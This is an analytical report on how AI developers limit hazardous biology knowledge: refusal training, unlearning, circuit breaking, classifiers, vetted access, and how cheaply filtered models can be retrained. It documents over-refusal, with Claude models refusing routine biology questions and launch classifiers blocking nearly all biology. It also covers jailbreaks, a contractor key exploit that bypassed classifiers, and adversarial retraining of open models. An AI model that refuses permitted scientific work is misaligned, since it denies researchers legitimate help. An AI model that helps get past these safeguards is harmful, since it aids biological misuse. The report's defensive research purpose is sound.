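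The tradeoff is different for open-weight models because developers who publish the weights can't rely on classifiers, so they have fewer alternatives to filtering. But they also can't publish a less filtered version for vetted biologists alone, since anyone could download it. Biologists who depend on open models, for instance because they can't send patient data to an outside company, would have to use the filtered model or add the missing knowledge themselves.

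## Training a model to decline or to lose knowledge

Every filter misses some hazardous text, and a developer may keep dual-use biology in the training data so that the model can help doctors and researchers. The pretrained model therefore contains knowledge that the developer doesn't want every user to have. The developer can train the model to decline hazardous requests, try to suppress the knowledge, or check users' prompts and the model's responses.

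### How refusal training works

Developers begin with a written policy that sets out which requests the model should refuse, answer in part or answer fully. OpenAI takes the principles for its biology policy from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Developers then collect example requests. Some are plainly hazardous and some plainly harmless, but the most useful ones are close to the line between the two. If every example that mentions a virus is hazardous, the model can score well by refusing any request that contains the word, and it will then refuse to help a student revising for an exam.

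The model writes several answers to each request, and graders, who may be people or other models, score them against the policy. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In a common version, it tries to maximise the average of

*R*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × *D*,

where *R*(*x*, *y*) is the grade for answer *y* to request *x*, *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its behaviour before this training, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. Without the penalty, the model might learn odd phrasings that the graders happen to like, or get worse at unrelated tasks. Grading answers about biology also takes expertise. OpenAI had people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology help create and validate the data for its evaluations.

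The grade depends only on the answer, so this procedure doesn't reward the model for losing knowledge. Refusal training makes the model less likely to help but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still elicit it.

### Partial answers to dual-use questions

OpenAI previously trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. Under its 2025 policy, models still refuse explicitly harmful requests but can give general answers to dual-use questions. The company considers detailed step-by-step instructions and advice on troubleshooting laboratory work risky in the wrong hands.

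A simple calculation shows why a partial answer can be better than either extreme. Let *q* be the probability that the person asking means harm. A full answer is worth 1 to an honest user and does harm *c* if the user is malicious. A partial answer keeps a share *s* of the benefit and a share *t* of the harm. Refusing is worth 0, and the other two options are worth

full answer: (1 − *q*) − *qc*

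partial answer: *s*(1 − *q*) − *tqc*.

Suppose one asker in 1,000 is malicious (*q* = 0.1%), *c* is 2,000, and a partial answer keeps 60% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm. The full answer is worth about −1 and the partial answer about +0.4, so the partial answer is the best choice. If someone explicitly asks for a weapon and *q* is 50%, the partial answer is worth about −100 and the model should refuse. These numbers are invented, but the results match both halves of OpenAI's policy.

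Partial answers also depend less on guessing what the user intends. A model that chooses between full help and refusal has to judge a request by how it sounds, and a malicious user can invent an innocent story. A limit on detail applies to every user. But someone can ask many general questions and piece the answers together, so developers also watch for patterns across an account's requests.

The approach works badly when *t* is close to *s*, meaning that the useful detail and the dangerous detail are the same. This is often true of troubleshooting, because the same advice could fix a student's failed experiment or an attacker's. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill, and the best models now far outscore specialists on it. OpenAI is therefore withholding from the public help that its models are unusually good at giving. The company openly accepts this tradeoff, describing its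 default for the general public as intentionally cautious.

### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning and circuit breaking work on the model's internal processing. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. For a text *x*, *h*(*x*) is this internal state, and *h₀*(*x*) is the state of the original model, before the new training. Both methods try to change the internal state on a collection of hazardous text while keeping it the same on a collection of harmless text.

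The simplest form of unlearning runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting hazardous text. But there is no limit to how badly a model can predict something, and this can wreck its command of language in general. A method published in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark gives the training a fixed target instead. It minimises

‖*h*(hazardous) − *r*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(harmless) − *h₀*(harmless)‖²,

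where *r* is a fixed list of random numbers, ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists, and *α* sets how much the harmless text counts. The first term pushes the model into the same meaningless state whenever it reads hazardous material, so its later layers have little to work with. The second term penalises any change in how it processes everything else.

Circuit breaking keeps the second term, or something close to it, but has no fixed target. It only requires the new state to be unlike the old one. Its first term is

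max(0, cos[*h*(hazardous), *h₀*(hazardous)]),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original state were (3, 4) and the new one (4, −3), the products 3 × 4 and 4 × (−3) would cancel, the cosine would be 0 and the training would have nothing more to gain. The hazardous examples include harmful answers as well as requests. The disruption is therefore meant to start when the model begins to write such an answer, however the user phrased the question. The output then tends to collapse into nonsense, whereas a model with only refusal training would politely decline.

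| Method | What it changes | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Which requests the model answers | Willingness |
| Training on partial answers | How much detail it gives | Willingness |
| Unlearning | How it processes text on a hazardous subject | Knowledge |
| Circuit breaking | Its internal state as it produces a hazardous answer | Ability to use the knowledge |
| Deployment classifier | Nothing inside the model | What reaches the user |

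Training aimed at a model's knowledge doesn't necessarily erase it. After either kind of training, a low score on a biology test may mean that the facts are gone, or only that the question now disrupts the model. The low WMDP-Bio scores that O'Brien and colleagues got from circuit breaking, for example, could have either cause. Rathi and Radford doubt that a developer can cleanly remove one subject from a finished model, because models don't store knowledge in separable pieces. How well the suppression withstands further training is a separate question.

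The training preserves only the knowledge that the harmless text covers. If that text includes cookery and history but no ordinary virology, the model can lose its knowledge of virology without penalty. If it includes virology very close to the hazardous material, the two terms conflict, and *α* determines which has more effect. A developer who can't separate dual-use documents for a filter will have the same trouble separating them here.

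### Refusal in a model that lacks the knowledge

A developer who filters hazardous material out of the training data still needs the model to refuse hazardous requests. Users can paste in documents that were not in the training data, and a model trained without material on a subject may confidently make up an answer. Researchers had reason to worry that filtering would make refusal harder to teach, since a model might need to recognize hazardous material to refuse requests about it.

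Rathi and Radford cite several earlier studies that supported this fear. Models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text produced less of it but were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. In their own experiment, they found the opposite. After they removed medical words from the training data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned to refuse better than an unfiltered model.

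The two results may not conflict. Toxicity is a manner of speaking that can appear in any conversation, and a model that has seen little of it may fail to recognise it. Medicine has its own vocabulary, which might stand out as unfamiliar to a model that has rarely or never had to predict it, making refusal easier to train. If this explanation is right, such a model might also refuse other unfamiliar but harmless subjects, so a developer would need to check for that. The models were small and medicine was only a stand-in for hazardous biology, but the result removes one argument for leaving hazardous text in the training data and means that a developer can plausibly combine filtering with refusal training.

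### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers of closed models add safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest example, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, whose safeguards are looser. Anthropic has restricted access to the capability without removing it.

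When classifiers flag a request to Fable as falling within a protected area of biology, a model from the less capable Opus series answers instead. Anthropic trains these classifiers from a written set of rules that it calls a constitution. In August 2026, it revised the classifiers. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, took comments from internal and external experts, generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifiers and checked that they still caught harmful and dual-use research.

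The hard cases resemble those in refusal training. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Because such work is hard to tell from misuse, the company also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless. At the June launch of Fable 5, the margin was so wide that the classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

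Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that all the safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists could still be blocked much more often than that, since few people ask about biology. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers stopped all of those and no others, the average would be 3% even though biologists were blocked every time they asked about their field.

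The transfer to Opus protects less when the two models are closer in capability, and in biology the gap may be small. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, although Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's overall level of biological capability. On a protein-design test in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6%. As the fallback model improves, it needs stronger safeguards, and users of Opus 5.5 are now told that it has them for this reason.

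Other layers work more slowly. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, pays people who report universal ones, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Mowshowitz reads the August 2026 Risk Report as showing that the UK's AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. OpenAI can investigate users flagged by its monitors and, in egregious cases, report them to the police.

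### Eleven months without classifiers

Someone can accidentally switch off a protective layer outside the model, a weakness that a change to the weights does not have. For example, Anthropic's classifiers missed contractor conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, as the company disclosed in the same Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the gap covered all traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

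The cause was a flag meant for internal use, which turned off blocking and logging. No review system received the conversations, so nobody could have noticed a problem without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes. The main protection left was whatever refusals the models had learned, and these can fail too, as they did in the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

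Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and the other 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

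The review is more reassuring about ordinary contractors than about red-teamers. Anthropic acknowledges that a vendor could probably have hired an attacker as a red-teamer, and a red-teamer could ask for hazardous material without seeming out of place. The figures imply 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If the 30 came from that group, finding nothing in them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 concerning transcripts among the 378. The review also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

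In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out. The company says finding the larger gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would suspect they had found a route without classifiers and had not needed a jailbreak.

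### What refusals cost scientists

Refusals draw many complaints but have rarely been measured. The best public figures come from BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts with doctorates wrote for SecureBio. The prompts fall into three tiers: subjects that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, potentially risky subjects that verified researchers should be able to use, and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. The benchmark gives one score for refusing hazardous prompts and another for answering benign ones. Both scores matter because a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect score on the first.

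SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to answering 57%. These prompts include borderline biology, so the model probably answers a larger share of everyday questions. Because refusal rates can change this quickly, the figures in a launch document can be out of date within weeks.

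Anthropic's own figure, the 85% cut in Fable 5's transfers, is harder to interpret because the company gave no starting rate. If the classifiers had been stopping 40% of harmless questions, they would still stop 6% after the cut, compared with 1.5% if they had started at 10%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the same 85% to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so professional researchers may have seen little of the improvement.

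In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models to research how a published laboratory method removes human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open models scored between 60% and 85%. One of the two best answers cost five cents. Constantinides also found Claude's safeguards erratic. In the same week, Claude refused a question about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses.

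This test used one question, graded by the person who wrote it, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses or whether open models are generally as good. But it does raise a serious objection to strict safeguards. If a free model gives the same answer, a refusal delays the scientist without protecting anyone. The refusal may also reduce oversight, because the scientist moves to a model that no company monitors, and an attacker can do the same.

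The objection is sound for material that open models already handle well, which developers have little reason to block. It is weaker for the most capable models, which Constantinides and Quick did not test. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If so, its safeguards are still useful despite open models, though the company would need to keep comparing the two, since open models may later be able to do what only Fable 5 can do now. A classifier that sorts requests by subject can't make this distinction, so it blocks routine virology questions along with those that only a frontier model could answer.

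### Access for vetted researchers

Developers address these drawbacks mainly through trusted access. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was developing rules to give vetted institutions its "maximally helpful" models. Anthropic had already let some users work without its blocking classifiers, after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had adequate information security. It now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, in which professionals use Mythos with safeguards suited to research while all other safeguards stay on.

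The scientific benefit could be considerable. Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to particular targets, which is the first step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but when a biologist asks it for this kind of work, Opus answers instead.

Access has widened slowly. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, but the programme had only its first participants in September, and Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Approved users can also lose access. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the government approved. By default, Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring,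 which may be a problem for a laboratory with confidential results.

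## Whether the removal holds up

Vetting and monitoring work only while the developer controls the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, can continue its training. A developer who has removed hazardous knowledge therefore needs to know how hard it would be for someone else to put it back. Researchers call this difficulty tamper resistance, and often measure it by how much further training a model needs before it does as well on the removed subject as a model that never had the safeguard.

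Further training can also show whether a model with a low score in biology lacks the facts or fails to use them. If training on an unrelated subject brings the score back up, the model must still have had the facts, because the new text couldn't have taught them.

### Harmless further training

Most people who retrain an open model have ordinary reasons, such as adapting it to their company's documents. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training their models further on general text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, and those models' scores on the proxy questions rose, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

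The knowledge was therefore still in the model after circuit breaking, and a user with no hazardous text could restore it, even by accident. Filtering removes that risk. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering largely addresses the threat from people with very few resources.

A closed model's safeguards can also weaken from one version to the next. SecureBio found this with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the cause may not have been further training.

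### Deliberate retraining

Training a model on the subject its developer removed is a much harder test. Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of such training, and earlier methods of suppressing knowledge lasted a few hundred steps at most (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Filtering lasted far longer. O'Brien and colleagues found that after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models had learned some of the missing material but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model.

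The filtered models had not recovered all of their lost performance when this experiment ended at 10,000 steps. Another paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, cites the result as evidence that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance, and estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. That figure is closer to the price of one such experiment. A full recovery by the same method would cost more, but nobody has measured how much more.

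The experiment also doesn't show that the effect of filtering is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues claim "resistance" rather than "robustness" because they expect that enough good text would eventually defeat the filter. Their models withstood the attempts they made, but a different attempt might succeed sooner. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse in a short retraining test. That test was far shorter than the original, so it can't show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but it does weaken the argument that a model relearns slowly because the knowledge is missing.

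Computing is also a minor part of the cost. Someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They expect finding suitable text to be the main obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they are fairly harmless. Collecting truly hazardous text could be harder still, and would take expertise a novice lacks.

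However, only one person has to restore a model, because they can then publish it for everyone else to download. People have already removed refusals from many open models and released "uncensored" versions, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. A filter that would stop any novice working alone may therefore do little to stop novices once a skilled group has undone it.

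### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with a leading unlearning method, again using medicine as the stand-in. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, they summarise the result as a tenfold advantage for filtering, but the advantage depended heavily on the kind of filter.

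| Kind of filtering | Retraining needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 times as much |
| Showing medical words but not training the model to predict them | 3 times as much |
| Blanking out medical words | 13 times as much |

Before retraining, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost as soon as retraining began. A developer who compared only the scores at release would have chosen unlearning, the least durable safeguard.

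The figure of 1.5 for document filtering looks poor compared with the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where document filtering lasted more than ten times as long as circuit breaking and similar methods. The two studies used different models, filters and comparison methods. The most important difference may be what they measured. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, but it can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact or can infer it.

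Glarou and Jaggi also measured how well their models predicted medical papers, and the results fit this explanation. Their largest document-filtered model, with about a billion parameters, caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after only 100,000 tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up on factual questions after 300 million tokens. A claim that a safeguard "withstands" some number of tokens therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

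The paper's own method, which actively suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining, raised the retraining requirement from 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, a twentyfold increase but still less text than 20 average novels. Token filtering roughly doubled the requirement, and unlearning applied on top of document filtering raised it by about half. Even after the suppressed model had caught up on medical papers, it was still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered model at the end of the longest retraining run, though no worse than the token-filtered one.

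Unlearning may still improve. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that left models with substantially less of the unwanted knowledge after retraining. The addition had little effect on the models' general knowledge and worked on more than one model family.

### Text that the user supplies

Filtering controls what a model learns during training, so it can't stop the model from using new information it is given later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers on proxy topics. Each model answered the questions twice, once without the abstract and once with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

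Circuit breaking held up much better here. It disrupts the processing of hazardous material wherever the material comes from, so the models often failed even when they were given the answer. Models with both safeguards resisted retraining about as well as filtered models and also resisted supplied text. But every defence failed when the team retrained a model and then gave it the relevant text.

| What happens to the model | Circuit breaking alone | Filtering alone |
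|---|---|---|
| Training on unrelated text | Soon fails | Holds |
| Training on the removed subject | Soon fails | Slows recovery |
| The user supplies the relevant text | Mostly holds | Fails |
| Retraining and supplied text together | Fails | Fails |

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using text it is given, but this may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person can find it with the same tool, so the model probably adds little. The novice trial by Zhang and colleagues supports this, because models gave no advantage on the one task for which every participant had the source paper.

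This reasoning is strongest for a single fact in a single document. In the *Deep Ignorance* test, each abstract contained the answer, so a non-expert could have found it by reading. Real laboratory problems often require someone to find many papers, judge which ones apply and combine their findings. A strong model working as an agent can do much of this with nothing from the user except permission to search. No published experiment has measured how much a filtered frontier model with a search tool would help a novice.

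Even then, filtering might make a closed model easier to supervise. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without the knowledge would have to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning. A classifier that reads this reasoning would have more evidence of what the user is trying to do.

### The protein-model study

The fullest evidence on whether a clean filter lasts comes from biological design tools. In October 2026, researchers at the UK's AISI and several other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tested models that learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts text. The team trained the models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

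Filtering made models worse at predicting viral proteins, and made the larger ones worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, but it barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size because unfiltered models learned more about viruses as they got larger. Between the smallest size and the largest, filtered models made only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement on viral mutations, but 99% of their improvement on other mutations. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, though, so the filter worked less evenly than the averages suggest.

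Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, cost just under $80, and made the model only slightly worse at other proteins. Even harmless further training, on non-viral proteins alone, brought a filtered model 63% of the way to the original unfiltered model's score for predicting the effects of viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so it stayed ahead. Filtering was therefore less stable under harmless training here than in *Deep Ignorance*.

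AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes data filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The new result undermines that justification for protein models.

Harmful knowledge may also persist in the genome model Evo 2 despite filtering, and common techniques can recover it, according to Scale, which studied the model with SecureBio and several universities.

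The study is a weaker guide to language models. Viral proteins are much easier to identify than hazardous paragraphs on the web, so the filter was unusually clean, and it is more worrying that undoing it was still cheap. However, the missing proteins are easy to get from public databases, and the $80 doesn't include the cost of finding them. For language models, finding suitable text may be the most expensive part. Protein models of this kind also can't read a document or advise a novice, so the study doesn't show whether a filtered language model could use hazardous text supplied to it, or how much it would help a novice.

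The protein study therefore shows that computing costs alone won't protect a filtered model of this size if the missing data is public. It does not show whether hazardous text is scarce enough to protect a language model. The study recommends controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. One result gives some support to controlling data, because a model that had not seen a family of viruses did not readily learn about it from other families.

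### Whether larger models are harder to restore

The studies seem to disagree about how model size affects the amount of retraining needed. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less as a proportion of their pretraining, while the protein team found that larger models need more.

Most of the disagreement comes from how much pretraining the models had. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, as developers normally do, while the protein team used the same amount of data at every size. Suppose that undoing a filter always takes a million tokens. As a share of the pretraining data, that falls to a tenth of its earlier value if a model ten times larger is trained on ten times as much text, but stays the same if the amount of text doesn't change.

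Glarou and Jaggi's largest model had nine times as many parameters as their smallest and was trained on nine times as much text. Undoing document filtering took about 130,000 tokens for the smallest and 100,000 for the largest, so the tokens needed fell about twelvefold as a proportion of the original training text. But each token takes more computation in a larger model, so the total computation needed to undo the filtering rose about sevenfold.

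The total measures the resources an attacker needs, and it increased with model size in the protein study too. The proportion compares restoring a filtered model with training a new one from scratch. By that measure, restoring a language model becomes more advantageous as models get larger.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. In the protein models, the number of tokens needed also rose with size, at least between 150 million and 650 million parameters. The estimate for the 3-billion-parameter model is too imprecise to show whether the rise continued. The team attributes the rise to filtering, which leaves larger models further behind even though they learn faster from each batch of data. Document filtering in language models showed no such rise, but Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method did.

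The protein team thinks the cost of restoring a model could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than their biggest would cost roughly $8,000. That might deter a curious individual, but a small organisation could easily afford it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The experiments described so far measure how much a safeguard slows an attacker down. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous the model could become if an attacker succeeded. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology.

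The retrained model almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. It scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it was one point ahead. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. On SecureBio's tests, the retrained model scored about the same as o3. It was generally the most capable open model in the comparison, but only by small margins. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

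The comparison with other open models was, if anything, unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain the others in the same way. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because o3 was already better than most virologists at troubleshooting questions. According to METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, o3 had also passed the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which tests error-finding. The "below High" verdict may therefore have depended heavily on ProtocolQA, whose relevance Epoch AI disputes.

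METR reviewed only the method of retraining and testing, not whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI told METR that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how close the retrained model came to High.

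The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, as well as some legitimate users. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The company intends no harm, but its model could be more capable than anything OpenAI tested.

The assessment also suggests that a mild reduction in biology text achieves little. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well in biology. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because halving a collection still leaves plenty of text that teaches the same facts.

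### From small models to frontier models

Researchers test durability on small models because they have to train each one from scratch, and on proxy knowledge because restoring real hazardous knowledge would be dangerous. Both choices make the results harder to apply to frontier models, with some errors overstating durability and others understating it.

Medicine has an enormous public literature, so anyone can find text to restore a model's medical knowledge. Hazardous biology is a much smaller subject, and some of its most important details may never have been published, so removing that knowledge might last longer than the medical experiments suggest. But the tests measure something narrower than the ability to help an attacker. A model could regain useful troubleshooting skill before its score on factual questions recovered, or regain the score and still give poor advice.

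Another problem is that most of these studies consider a model recovered once it matches an unfiltered model of the same size. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model did only slightly better on WMDP-Bio than the longest-answer rule, so a filtered model that fully recovered would give an attacker very little. A frontier model that regained only half of what filtering had removed might still contain far more dangerous knowledge.

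Larger models may also need fewer examples, so Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could stop improving with model size. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from passages that a filter misses or from a few documents found with a search tool. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and those in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion. The *Deep Ignorance* models also weren't trained as assistants, so they couldn't search, plan or work through a long task as current agents do.

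The model that OpenAI retrained is much larger, but there was no unfiltered version to compare it with. The assessment therefore shows what retraining achieved in 2025, but not how much the filter slowed it down. Retraining methods will also keep improving, while the published weights stay the same. A developer can retest a closed model and strengthen its safeguards, but a filter in a published model has to withstand methods invented after the developer tested it.
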